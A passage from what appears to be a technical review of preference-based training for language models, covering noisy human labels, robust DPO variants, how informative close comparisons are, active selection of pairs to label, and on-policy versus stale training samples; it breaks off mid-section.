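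Xu and colleagues therefore let the flip probability ε vary from pair to pair. Their method, FA-DPO, assumes that a person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model and that some outside influence may then reverse the label. If p = σ(m) is the model's probability for the recorded label before any reversal, the label's overall probability is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), and the loss is minus the logarithm of this. A small logistic model estimates ε for each pair from the responses' lengths, how predictable their wording is under the language model, and their predicted rewards. Training alternates between updating this logistic model and updating the policy.

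The table gives the weight on a pair under each method when ε is 0.2. A negative weight pushes against the recorded label.

| Predicted margin m | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

FA-DPO gives almost no weight to a pair when the policy's preference strongly contradicts the label. This protects the policy when a hurried annotator chose the worse carpet answer. It also slows learning when the annotator was right and the policy was wrong, unless the estimated ε is lower for that pair.

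The method's guarantees depend on that estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that the policy learns what it would have learned from clean labels if the flip model is accurate, and that the flip model's training converges quickly if the policy already predicts clean preferences correctly. Each part therefore depends on the other being accurate, so in practice training needs a warm-up period. The flip rate is especially hard to estimate for close pairs. When p is ½, the overall probability is ½ for every value of ε, so labels on evenly matched responses contain no information about how often labels were flipped. The flip model has to extrapolate from pairs with a larger quality gap, assuming that the same features matter.

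In the main experiments, the flips did depend on such features. Xu and colleagues reversed labels in UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-rated responses, choosing pairs by length, predictability and predicted reward. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on the result and measured how often its implied rewards ranked clean test pairs correctly:

| Labels reversed | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
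|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

FA-DPO does about as well with 40 per cent of labels reversed as with 20, which suggests that the reversals were easy to predict from the features. The flip model used only the length features in these runs, so it lacked some of the inputs that determined the flips, but the flips still came from a logistic rule of the same form as its own. Human mistakes may be much less regular. To start from cleaner data, the researchers also removed pairs whose scores differed by 0.5 or less before reversing any labels, so the experiment provides little evidence about close pairs.

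Dynamic margins avoid estimating a flip rate. Some preference losses use −log σ(m − γ), where m is the predicted margin and γ is the target amount by which the chosen response should win. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) give each pair its own target. Their method, γ-PO, raises the target for pairs with a large margin and lowers it for pairs with a small one. A penalty keeps the targets from drifting too far apart. The weight on a pair is σ(γ − m), so at a margin of 0.2, lowering the target from 0.5 to 0 reduces the weight from 0.57 to 0.45.

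γ-PO assumes that a pair with a small predicted margin is ambiguous. But the policy may just not have learned an obvious difference yet, in which case γ-PO down-weights a useful example. Sun and colleagues also derive a link to label smoothing, but the derivation requires the change in the target to be much smaller than the predicted margin. That condition fails near a margin of zero, where the method is supposed to smooth most and where, by their measurements, most pairs lie. Because the derivation matches the values of the two losses, its formula also gives a negative smoothing rate when the margin is positive and the target goes down. Comparing gradients makes the link more plausible, since lowering the target and smoothing the label both reduce a pair's weight.

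On Mistral-7B, γ-PO beat SimPO, the fixed-target method it extends, by 6.5 percentage points in length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. rDPO beat DPO by only 1.2 points on the same benchmark. A reward model labelled the data in these experiments. It scored five responses to each prompt, and the best and worst became a pair. Because no person labelled the pairs, and choosing the best and worst favours wide quality gaps, the gain is not evidence that γ-PO corrects human errors on close pairs.

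### Why reward models tolerate random flips

Reward models can learn from noisy data. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly reversed 30 per cent of the labels in four preference datasets and trained four models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on each dataset. The models kept between 78.9 and 95.4 per cent of their best accuracy.

This measure makes the results look slightly better than they are, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. If a model's best accuracy were 70 per cent, random guessing would keep 71 per cent of it. Still, most of the results were above 90 per cent, because random reversals weaken a preference without changing which response is preferred. They turn a clean probability p into 0.3 + 0.4p, so a response that would have won 90 per cent of the time now wins 66 per cent of the time. Consistent with this, Shen and colleagues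 found that the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 as they added noise.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used noise closer to human labelling noise. A 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the true reward, and smaller models learned from up to 300,000 comparisons of responses to 1,000 prompts. The noisy runs drew each label from the Bradley-Terry model, which made 33.6 per cent of labels differ from the noiseless ones. Each trained model then picked the best of many new responses, and the study measured the true reward of its choice.

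The gain still grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, this curve explained 95 per cent of the variation with noise and 99 per cent without. The fit describes only the shape of the growth, so the noise may still have reduced the gain.

These flips fell mostly on close pairs, which makes the result harder to dismiss than one with uniform noise. But the pairs were not selected for closeness, so the data still included pairs with wider quality gaps that could establish the broad order. Each prompt also had 300 pairs, so other comparisons on the same prompt could offset a bad label. Human datasets seldom have enough pairs per prompt for this. Khorasani and colleagues found that 6,764 of the 6,765 prompts in the HelpSteer2 training data had only one distinct pair of responses.

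The simulated labels also erred in the way the loss assumes. Human errors can consistently favour one kind of answer, and a small bias matters most when the quality gap is small. Suppose annotators treat an answer as 0.5 better than it is because it is longer. When the better answer is the shorter one and the true gap is 3, the share of annotators who pick the worse answer rises only from 5 to 8 per cent. When the gap is 0.2, it rises from 45 to 57 per cent, a majority. More labels of this kind would make a reward model more confident in the wrong order. In a mixed dataset, pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly better can correct the bias towards length, but a developer who keeps only close pairs removes them.

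Some evidence suggests that patterned flips do more harm than uniform ones. When Xu and colleagues reversed 30 per cent of UltraFeedback labels according to features, DPO kept 81 per cent of its original accuracy. In Shen and colleagues' uniform test on the same dataset, a reward model of similar size kept 95 per cent. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and training methods, and Xu and colleagues' run without added flips also had more training pairs.

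Ranking accuracy may fall only slightly even when the policy's responses get much worse. On another dataset, HH_Golden, Xu and colleagues found that reversing 10 per cent of labels lowered DPO's accuracy from 98.9 to 93.5 per cent. But a judging model preferred the trained policy's responses to the starting model's in 34 per cent of comparisons, down from 87 per cent.

### Mistakes and differences of taste

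Some pairs, unlike those discussed so far, have no better response, because people want different things. If someone asks how to remove a wine stain, one annotator may prefer a single line of advice and another a numbered list with warnings about wool, and neither is mistaken.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined disagreements in datasets that keep each annotator's vote. They sorted the causes into ten categories under four headings: unclear prompts, response style, refusals, and annotation errors. Most disagreements came from causes such as unclear prompts and style, so they are not all noise.

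The experts who ranked research reports also seem to have applied different standards. Hwang and colleagues asked them to rate separate aspects of some reports and compared these ratings with their overall rankings. One expert's rankings followed the relevance and completeness of the reports most closely, while another put much more weight on whether citations supported the claims. These differences do not look like random errors, but it is hard to say how common they are with only five experts.

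In a follow-up, the experts reviewed 151 cases in which they had disagreed with an AI judge about whether a passage was relevant. They could keep their answer, switch to the AI's, or call the difference subjective. They switched more often when the questions were only near their own field, and called the difference subjective more often when they had written the questions themselves. A switch is a reasonable sign that the expert's first answer was wrong, although an expert can also give up a correct answer because the AI's explanation is persuasive.

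Repeated judgments offer another way to separate labelling error from differences in taste, because a person's taste should not change much in three days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants failed to pick the same answer again in 32 per cent of cases. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work in which different annotators agreed on 73 per cent of general instructions and so disagreed on 27 per cent. The similarity of these rates is only weak evidence that error alone could explain disagreement between people, because the studies used different prompts, responses and rating scales.

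A proper test would collect both kinds of repeat on the same pairs. Let W be the rate at which a person contradicts herself and B the rate at which two people disagree. If errors are independent and equally common on all pairs, the share of pairs on which two people truly want different things is

(B − W) / (1 − 2W)

If W is 20 per cent and B is 35 per cent, this gives 25 per cent. Ordinary datasets lack the repeats needed for the calculation, because annotators rarely see the same pair twice.

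Developers who look for pairs of similar quality by selecting near-even votes also pick up pairs that divide people by taste. If 60 per cent of people prefer one response, the Bradley-Terry model assigns the pair a gap of about 0.4, but the same split can arise when everyone has a strong preference and 40 per cent hold the opposite one. Extra votes reduce error, but in this case they would only give a more precise estimate of the split. A reward model with one score per response can learn the average preference, and a noise correction may treat the minority's votes as flipped labels.

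## How much a close comparison can teach

People often disagree about close pairs, so labels on them are noisy, but they can still be useful. The disagreement also makes each vote hard to predict, and a predictable vote adds little to a dataset. Fisher information accounts for both effects by measuring how precisely an observation lets us estimate an unknown quantity. If each of n independent labels has Fisher information I, the standard error of a good estimate is about 1/√(nI), so doubling I halves the number of labels needed for the same precision.

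### Information about the gap and about the reward

Take a pair with quality gap Δ and let p = σ(Δ) be the probability that an annotator picks the better response. If Δ rises slightly, the log-probability of the label changes at a rate of 1 − p when the annotator picked the better response, and at a rate of −p when she picked the worse one. Fisher information is the average square of this rate:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

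This measure of how informative a pair is is largest at Δ = 0, where it equals 0.25, and falls to 0.045 at a gap of 3. By this measure, the closest pairs are the most informative, even after accounting for their noise.

But nobody trains a reward model to learn the gap of a single pair. Developers want a rule that also scores new responses. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, with weights θ, and let z be the difference between the features of the two responses, so that Δ = θ·z. By the chain rule, the information that one label contains about θ is

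p(1 − p) zzᵀ

which is a matrix when there are several features. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, built a method for choosing pairs on this expression.

With a single feature the matrix reduces to the number p(1 − p)z². Suppose the reward of an answer about carpet stains depends only on its accuracy, and θ is the value of one unit of accuracy. Two answers of nearly equal accuracy have a small z, and it is hard to estimate θ from them for the same reason that it is hard to measure the slope of a road from two points a metre apart. Since z = Δ/θ, the information equals p(1 − p)Δ²/θ². With θ set to 1, it behaves very differently from the information about Δ:

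| Quality gap Δ | Annotators who pick the better response | Information about Δ | Information about θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.248 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.439 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.283 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.089 |

The information a label gives about θ peaks when the gap Δ satisfies Δ · tanh(Δ/2) = 2, which happens at about 2.4. At that gap, 92 per cent of annotators agree on the better response, and one label gives as much information as about 7.5 labels at a gap of 0.5. If careless clicks also reverse 10 per cent of all labels, the peak moves down to about 1.8, but a label there still gives as much information as five labels at a gap of 0.5.

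The calculation concerns the size of θ. With only one feature, ranking responses requires only the sign of θ, and the best gap for learning the sign is even wider. On average, one label provides Δ · tanh(Δ/2) of evidence for θ over −θ, measured as a log-likelihood ratio. This keeps rising with the gap, and at a gap of 2.4 it is 16 times what it is at 0.5.

### Different content, equal value

Close pairs are much more informative when there are several features. Suppose people value thoroughness and clarity equally, so θ = (1, 1). One answer is 3 points more thorough and the other is 3 points clearer. Then z = (3, −3), and the gap is zero. A vote on this pair provides no information about how much people care about quality overall, but a lot about how they trade thoroughness against clarity. The information along that direction is ¼ × (3² + 3²) = 4.5.

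Two near-duplicates with z = (0.1, −0.1) also have a gap of zero and evenly split votes, but their information about the trade-off is only 0.005, which is 900 times less than for the previous pair. A pair in which one answer is 1.2 points better on both features has the supposedly ideal gap of 2.4, yet it contains no information about the trade-off. A reward model needs the trade-off to rank responses correctly, but it doesn't need the overall scale of the weights, because multiplying both by the same positive number leaves every ranking unchanged.

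The factor p(1 − p) is largest when votes are evenly split, and zzᵀ is larger when the responses differ more in content. A small gap is therefore an advantage if the responses still differ a lot in content, but a disadvantage if it is small because they are nearly the same.

A developer who borrowed the contrastive definition of hardness would look for chosen and rejected responses with similar embeddings (a small z) and would end up with near-duplicates. Training all of a reward model's layers can enlarge an initially small difference, as it can in a contrastive encoder. In that case z changes during training, and the formula holds only approximately. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that methods of this kind often depend on local approximations to the reward model.

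### How many votes settle a pair

Sometimes a developer does want to know the order of one particular pair, for instance to use it in a test set. If n people vote, the share who pick the better response has an average of p and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For the majority to be right 95 per cent of the time, p has to exceed ½ by 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

n = 2.71 · p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

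This comes to about 10 votes at a gap of 1, about 42 at 0.5 and about 270 at 0.2. The normal approximation is rough for small numbers of votes, but an exact count at a gap of 1 gives 11. For small gaps the formula is close to 10.8/Δ², so halving the gap quadruples the number of votes.

Choosing correctly also matters less for the close pair. Choosing the worse response loses 1 unit of reward when the gap is 1, but only 0.2 when the gap is 0.2. Compared with tossing a coin, choosing correctly 95 per cent of the time gains an average of 0.45 units on the wider pair, which takes 10 votes, and 0.09 units on the close pair, which takes 270. Each vote on the wider pair therefore gains about 135 times as much reward.

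### Choosing pairs by their information

Reward models learn from many pairs at once, so in practice the pairs to label should be chosen as a set. Shen, Sun and Ton add up the matrices p(1 − p)zzᵀ for each candidate set and choose the set whose total has the largest determinant, which statisticians call D-optimality. The determinant is large only if the set is informative in every direction. In the example with thoroughness and clarity, any number of labels on the pair (3, −3) gives a determinant of zero, because none of them contains information about the overall scale. Since p is unknown before the votes come in, the method estimates it with the current reward model. It uses the outputs of the model's last hidden layer for z.

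The experiments used prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, with responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. In each round the program drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, which makes 22,500 possible pairs, and selected between 125 and 1,000 of them for labelling. Shen, Sun and Ton compared eight selection rules by testing how well each trained model ranked 500 new responses to a prompt and how good its top choice was. Entropy sampling takes the pairs whose predicted vote is closest to even, which is about as near as active learning gets to choosing hard pairs. Another rule takes the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward.

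D-optimal selection, with or without an adjustment for pairs already labelled, did best on both measures and varied least between runs. It beat both entropy sampling, which uses only p, and a rule that maximises the determinant of the zzᵀ terms alone. The second rule resembles the one in *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons* (Guo, Dy and colleagues, 2019), which drops p(1 − p) by approximating the logistic model with a linear one. Both p(1 − p) and zzᵀ therefore seem to matter in practice.

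The program could also compare answers to different prompts, where an annotator would have to decide which answer served its own prompt better. This improved every rule, entropy sampling most of all. Based on the formula, the reason may be that near-ties between answers to different prompts are less likely to be near-duplicates and so have a larger z, but the experiment did not test this.

A separate reward model supplied all the labels in these experiments, so they say little about how the rules would cope with people's errors. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, used comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. Each run combined 32 to 512 human labels with 256 to 1,024 labels from a language model acting as judge. The selection rules chose which pairs the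 judge labelled. Du and colleagues then measured regret, the distance between the policy that the learned reward implies and the policy implied by a reference reward fitted to separate human votes:

| Rule for choosing pairs | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on human votes |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| Entropy sampling | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.2% |

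Entropy sampling did much worse on regret than random selection, and even worse than the starting model. Du and colleagues also improved on D-optimality, reaching a regret of 1.99 with a rule that discounts apparent information about human preferences if it could equally reflect the judge's bias. But the accuracies are within about a point of one another. Regret also depends on the scale of the rewards, since a larger scale concentrates the implied policy more on the highest-reward responses, and near-ties contain almost no information about scale. This may explain why entropy sampling looks so much worse on regret than on accuracy.

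Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, make the case for near-ties. They want a reward model that orders every pair in a pool correctly, including the second- and third-best answers to a prompt. A pair then needs more votes for as long as the confidence interval for its gap includes zero. Their rule picks the pair with the highest value of

half-width of the interval − |estimated gap|

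Once the interval lies entirely above or below zero, the pair gets no more votes, however wide the interval is.

Zhao and Jun show the benefit with an example of d pairs that depend on d unrelated features. All the gaps are 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. A rule that tries to reduce uncertainty equally everywhere uses as many votes on each easy pair as on the hard one, about d/ε² in total, while Zhao and Jun's rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the totals are 10,000 and 200 votes, leaving out constants and logarithms. The reduction comes entirely from the easy pairs. The near-tie still needs about 1/ε² votes, as in the calculation for a single pair, and whether learning its order justifies that many depends on what the reward model is for.

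Zhao and Jun also tested the rule on a dataset of human votes about helpfulness and harmlessness, training a linear reward on the features of a frozen language model. Averaged over 50 runs, the rule was consistently more accurate than the alternatives. D-optimal selection did well early but then improved little, while picking the smallest estimated gaps started slowly and eventually came close to the new rule. They attribute the stall to D-optimality not using the collected labels, although their formula for it includes the current estimate of θ, which depends on those labels. These results suggest that close pairs become more useful once a model has learned the broad order. A model trained on only a few hundred labels, as in some of the Arena runs, may not have reached that point.

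Selecting pairs also takes extra work, so it has to improve on random choice enough to justify that work. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that one active selection method gave online DPO almost no advantage over random pairs. However, the method favoured pairs with wide predicted margins, so this result did not test near-ties.

Robotics researchers had already found that the answer to a question can be hard to predict without being informative. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) chooses comparisons of robot movements by information gain, which is the uncertainty about a person's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the person's reward function were known. For two almost identical movements, both uncertainties are one bit, so the gain is zero. In simulations for *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), choosing questions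 this way led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on, and faster learning than volume removal, an older rule that tries to eliminate as many candidate reward functions as possible.

### Close differences and hidden ones

All these calculations treat an even vote as a sign of a small quality gap, but it can also mean that annotators missed a large one. Suppose one answer about the wine stain fluently and confidently recommends a cleaner that ruins wool, and the vote is nearly even because the annotators know nothing about wool.

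Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by writing the log-odds that a person picks the first response as

η + βΔ

Here Δ is the gap that the person would find after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier β (unrelated to the β in DPO) is how much of this gap affects the choice, and η is a default tendency, such as favouring the longer answer. The idea comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which gathering information takes effort, so people gather only some of it. Xing uses the formula as a working assumption, because it follows exactly from the theory only under special conditions.

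Without a default, β plays the role of 1/q in the earlier model of noisy prompts, and we can again learn only the product βΔ from votes. A gap of Δ = 0.2 with β = 1 and a gap of Δ = 4 with β = 0.05 both give a product of 0.2, so 55 per cent of people pick the better response in each case. The first pair is hard to judge because the responses are close in value, and the second because the difference between them is hard to see.

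When β and η are both zero, the label is a fair coin toss and contains no information about which response is better. More generally, the Fisher information about Δ is β²p(1 − p), so halving β, the fraction of a difference that annotators notice, cuts the information to at most about a quarter when the vote is near even. This weakens the case for near-ties with different content. D-optimal selection assumes that β is 1 for every pair. If β is actually 1/20, the label contains 1/400 as much information about Δ as the formula assigns to an evenly split pair.

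Xing also derives a lower limit on the number of votes needed to tell a gap of δ from a gap of −δ. If the chance of error is to be at most α, any method needs at least

4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

votes. For an error rate of 5 per cent and a product βδ of 0.2, this is 81. The majority vote needed about 270, so the limit is not tight, but it has the same dependence on the square of the gap and applies to every possible way of analysing the votes.

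Uneven attention can make a model learn the wrong ranking, not just learn slowly. In Xing's example, three answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. People easily notice B's advantage over C but mostly miss A's advantages over both. With one choice of numbers, 60 per cent prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer A to C, and 88 per cent prefer B to C, so the majority is right about every pair. Yet a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these votes ranks B above A, however many votes there are, because B's big win over C counts in B's favour and A's narrow win over C counts against A.

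This kind of inconsistency should show up in real votes. If each item has a single score, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C must add up to the log-odds of A over C. Xing checked this in Chatbot Arena data, treating each chatbot as an item and leaving out ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes. That left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 chatbots. The cyclic part, meaning the share of the squared log-odds that no set of scores can reproduce, was 4.2 per cent. In votes simulated from a fitted Bradley-Terry model, where the cyclic part arises only by chance, it averaged 2.5 per cent and reached 4.2 per cent in fewer than 1 per cent of simulations.

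A single score per chatbot therefore fits closely but not perfectly. The misfit may come from pooling votes on different prompts rather than from inattention, since one chatbot may be better at code and another at poetry. The result also depends somewhat on how ties are treated, which made up 31 per cent of the original data. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for each side, the excess was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level.

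Xing suggests recording how long people take to decide, and supports this with an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gaps were known. Across 31,854 trials, a choice contained 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and almost none about the size of the gap. Response time contained 0.035 bits about the size. It averaged 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap, so it might help to identify small gaps. It is less clear that response time would distinguish small gaps from hidden ones, because the experiment had no hidden gaps. For example, an annotator who doesn't know that a cleaner ruins wool might still choose quickly.

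### Which hard pairs repay careful judging

Careful judging helps mainly when the differences are hidden. Let β = 1 stand for a reader who checks everything relevant. For the pair with a gap of 4 and β = 0.05, a majority vote needs about 270 ordinary annotators to reach 95 per cent reliability. If a textile expert or a fact-checking tool raises β to 0.5, the share of correct votes rises from 55 to 88 per cent, and three votes are enough. For the pair with a gap of 0.2, people were already reading with full attention, so more care would not help. A mistake on that pair also matters only one-twentieth as much.

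A developer cannot observe β, but can have experts re-examine a sample of the pairs on which raters split evenly. If the experts mostly agree, the difference was probably hard for the original raters to see. If the experts also split, the responses may be equally good, or people may want different things. The experts can skip pairs that differ only in trivial wording.

They should not skip every pair of similar texts, though. Two answers about the wine stain might be identical except that one recommends cold water and the other hot water, which can set the stain. Their embeddings may be very close, but a knowledgeable reader can label the pair with confidence. Among hard preference pairs, this kind is the most like a hard negative in contrastive learning. A linear reward on frozen features would learn little from it because z is so small, so the model can learn much from the pair only if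 training can change its features.

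## Rejected responses that come from the policy being trained

When training changes a model's features, it also changes which examples are hard for it. A search engineer can handle this by picking new hard examples from the same documents, but a developer training a chatbot usually has it write new answers, which somebody then has to judge.

### Old passages and new answers

ANCE (approximate nearest neighbour negative contrastive estimation) keeps negatives hard in text search by periodically re-embedding every passage in the collection with a recent copy of the encoder and building a new index for fast similarity search. It then retrieves the passages closest to each training question and uses those not marked as relevant as hard negatives. Training continues while a second process builds the index, so the negatives come from a slightly outdated version of the encoder.

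For the question about the ice hockey league, an early encoder might rank any passage about ice hockey near the top, while a later one might rank only passages about the founding of sports leagues there. The hard negatives have changed, but each passage keeps its text and relevance label. Refreshing the negatives therefore takes computing time but no new labels, although it can bring up relevant passages that no assessor has looked at.

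Preference training can also reuse old responses, but a common alternative is on-policy sampling, in which the current policy generates new ones. (*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also counts responses from a recent checkpoint as on-policy.) The chosen and rejected responses then usually come from the same policy. The chosen response is just the sample preferred over the other, not a reference answer like a passage that an assessor marked as relevant. Both samples may be poor, and a response chosen in one comparison may be rejected in another.

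### One round of training

Suppose the policy answers the question about the wine stain twice, choosing each word at random according to its probabilities. One answer recommends salt and the other recommends scrubbing. An annotator marks the salt answer as better, and training raises its probability relative to the other's. After many such steps on many prompts, the developer asks the updated policy for two new answers. Both recommend salt, and they differ only in whether to blot the stain first. The old label doesn't indicate which of these is better, so the annotator has to compare again.

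DPO can keep pushing down a rejected response after the policy has practically stopped writing it. With β at 0.1, a predicted margin of 1 means that the log-probabilities of the two responses have moved 10 apart. If all of this change fell on the rejected response, the policy would be about 22,000 times less likely to write it than the reference model was. (The chosen response's probability usually changes too, and can even fall.) The pair would still have a weight of 0.27, more than half of its original 0.50. Meanwhile, the data doesn't include whatever mistakes the policy makes now.

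*Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) scored how useful each of 4,134 fixed pairs was for training after 50, 150 and 250 steps, and the rank correlation between early and late scores fell below 0.5. A developer who selects the best pairs before training will therefore have a rather poor selection by the end. The paper's remedy is to rescore the pairs periodically, as in ANCE, which needs no new labels. But rescoring can only find the most useful of the old comparisons.

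### Gaps that shrink as the samples become alike

New samples show what the policy currently does, but they may be harder to label. Suppose the rewards of its answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The difference D between two independent samples is then normal with standard deviation s√2, and the share of flipped labels is the average of σ(−|D|), the Bradley-Terry flip rate. Numerical integration gives:

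| Standard deviation of the rewards | Average quality gap | Labels flipped | Correct minus flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.26 | 17% | 66% |
| 1 | 1.13 | 27% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 37% | 26% |

The annotators are equally careful in all three rows. Only the policy has changed.

The training signal shrinks as well. Write w(y) for the probability that response y beats another fresh sample. At the start of a round in which the policy equals the reference model, every pair has the same weight, and the average DPO update is proportional to the average of

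(w(y) − ½) · ∇log π(y|x)

where ∇log π(y|x) is the direction that makes y more likely. If all the samples are equally good, w(y) is ½ for each of them and the average update is zero. The update from any single pair needn't be small, however, so what remains is noise.

More training doesn't always narrow the spread of rewards among a policy's responses. If the reference model's rewards are exactly normal, the best policy under the usual KL penalty has a higher average reward but the same standard deviation, because multiplying a normal distribution by exp(r/β) and renormalizing only shifts it. The spread shrinks if quality has a ceiling. For example, once most answers to a simple question are correct, further training mainly removes the wrong ones.

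In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems by pairing a correct sampled answer with an incorrect one. For roughly half the problems in a batch, the samples were all correct or all incorrect, so there was no pair to train on. A program that checks answers can skip such a problem, but an annotator who must choose a winner will produce a label anyway. The policy's choice of next word also became much more predictable during online training on maths, though less so on open-ended chat prompts. *AIPO* (2024) reports that self-generated chosen and rejected responses are markedly more alike than responses from elsewhere, and that a reward model has trouble ranking them.

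Sampling more responses can widen the gap again. Among eight samples with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best and the worst differ by about 1.4 on average, and people comparing two responses that far apart would pick the worse one about 20 per cent of the time. But someone first has to read all eight to find the best and the worst, which is a lot of work for one label.

### Who labels the new pairs

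In their chat experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues trained on 1,000 prompts for 1,500 steps, or about 47 passes of 32 steps each. Ordinary DPO with one pair per prompt needs 1,000 labels, but if the policy writes a new pair for every prompt on every pass, people would have to label about 47,000 pairs. At two minutes per pair, the work would increase from 33 hours to almost 1,600.

Lanchantin and colleagues had a reward model score the responses, then paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. This makes fresh labels easy to get, but the reward model was trained on comparisons of older responses, and nobody checks its scores on new kinds of answer. In their experiments, the policy's chat responses grew longer during training because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. To deal with this, they adjusted for length when choosing which checkpoint to keep.

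Developers who want people to do the labelling can refresh the responses less often. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* describes generating one batch of on-policy pairs before training and mixing it with existing data. Developers can also label only some of the possible pairs. Ten responses to a prompt make 45 pairs, and *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) develops a way to choose among them under a fixed labelling budget, based on how good the final DPO policy is.

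Researchers can also decide in advance which response will lose. In *MACPO*, Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a copy of the model on undesirable answers and use its outputs as the rejected responses, while the chosen responses come from other models. They call the rejected responses hard negatives because the model itself might write something similar. As in contrastive learning, the label comes from how the pair was built, so no annotator has to compare the two answers. But the copy stays fixed while the policy trains, so its answers resemble the policy's less and less. The label is also wrong whenever the rejected answer is better than the chosen one.

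### When fresh samples help

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) directly tested how stale samples affect training. In one set-up, the policy generated between 64 and 256 responses at a time, and each update trained on 64 of them. Every update used fresh samples when the policy generated 64 at a time, but with 256, the last of the four updates used samples generated before the previous three. A reward model trained once on the original preference data scored every response, so fresher samples needed no new human labels.

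Fresh samples helped when the best responses were ones that the starting policy seldom wrote. When the reward favoured very short answers, for instance, policies trained on fresher samples learned faster and wrote shorter answers, but freshness made little difference when the reward favoured answers of average length. Explicit negatives also helped when the target was far from the starting policy. DPO then did much better than fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone, and DPO on fresh samples did best. When the target was close, DPO and fine-tuning did about equally well. Staleness was less harmful in PPO, a reinforcement learning method that corrects for old samples, which could take eight updates on the same batch without doing noticeably worse.

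These experiments used small models and mostly artificial rewards. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, compared the policy's own samples with a fixed set of responses from UltraFeedback over two rounds of DPO. A small ranking model, PairRM, labelled both kinds of pair, so the labels followed one standard. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

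| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Fixed | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own samples | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Fixed, then fixed | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Fixed, then own samples | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own samples, then fixed | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own samples, then own samples | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama 3, which had already had extensive training as an assistant, did clearly better with its own samples than with the fixed data. Zephyr, which had only been through supervised fine-tuning, did better on the fixed data at first and gained a lot from its own samples only afterwards. Phi-2 did better on the fixed data throughout. A weak policy samples poor answers, and the better of two poor answers is still not a good example to learn from. Encoders don't have this problem, because even a weak encoder searches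 a collection that people wrote.

Sun and colleagues explain the results by dividing training into an early stage that needs diverse responses and a later stage that needs good ones. To separate the effect of response quality from the effect of which model wrote the responses, they also trained Zephyr on pairs that Llama 3 had written. After a first round on fixed data, a second round on these pairs added 8.6 points, compared with 12.5 for Zephyr's own samples and 3.0 for more fixed data. Llama 3's pairs therefore gave more than half of the advantage that Zephyr's own samples had over fixed data, so much of the apparent benefit of on-policy sampling may come from better responses.

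They suggest using the policy's own samples in a round if PairRM ranks them above the fixed responses more than half the time. Before any training, the share was 62 per cent for Llama 3, 40 for Zephyr and 23 for Phi-2, and following the rule gave the better data in each case. The rule failed for Zephyr after a round on its own samples, when the share was 58 per cent but fixed data helped more. With a different loss, SLiC-HF, Llama 3 fell from 28.9 to 12.7 per cent when it was trained on fixed data and then, as the rule recommended, on its own samples.

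The experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues isolate staleness better, because even the offline responses came from the starting policy. They varied the number of training steps between updates of the model that wrote the responses:

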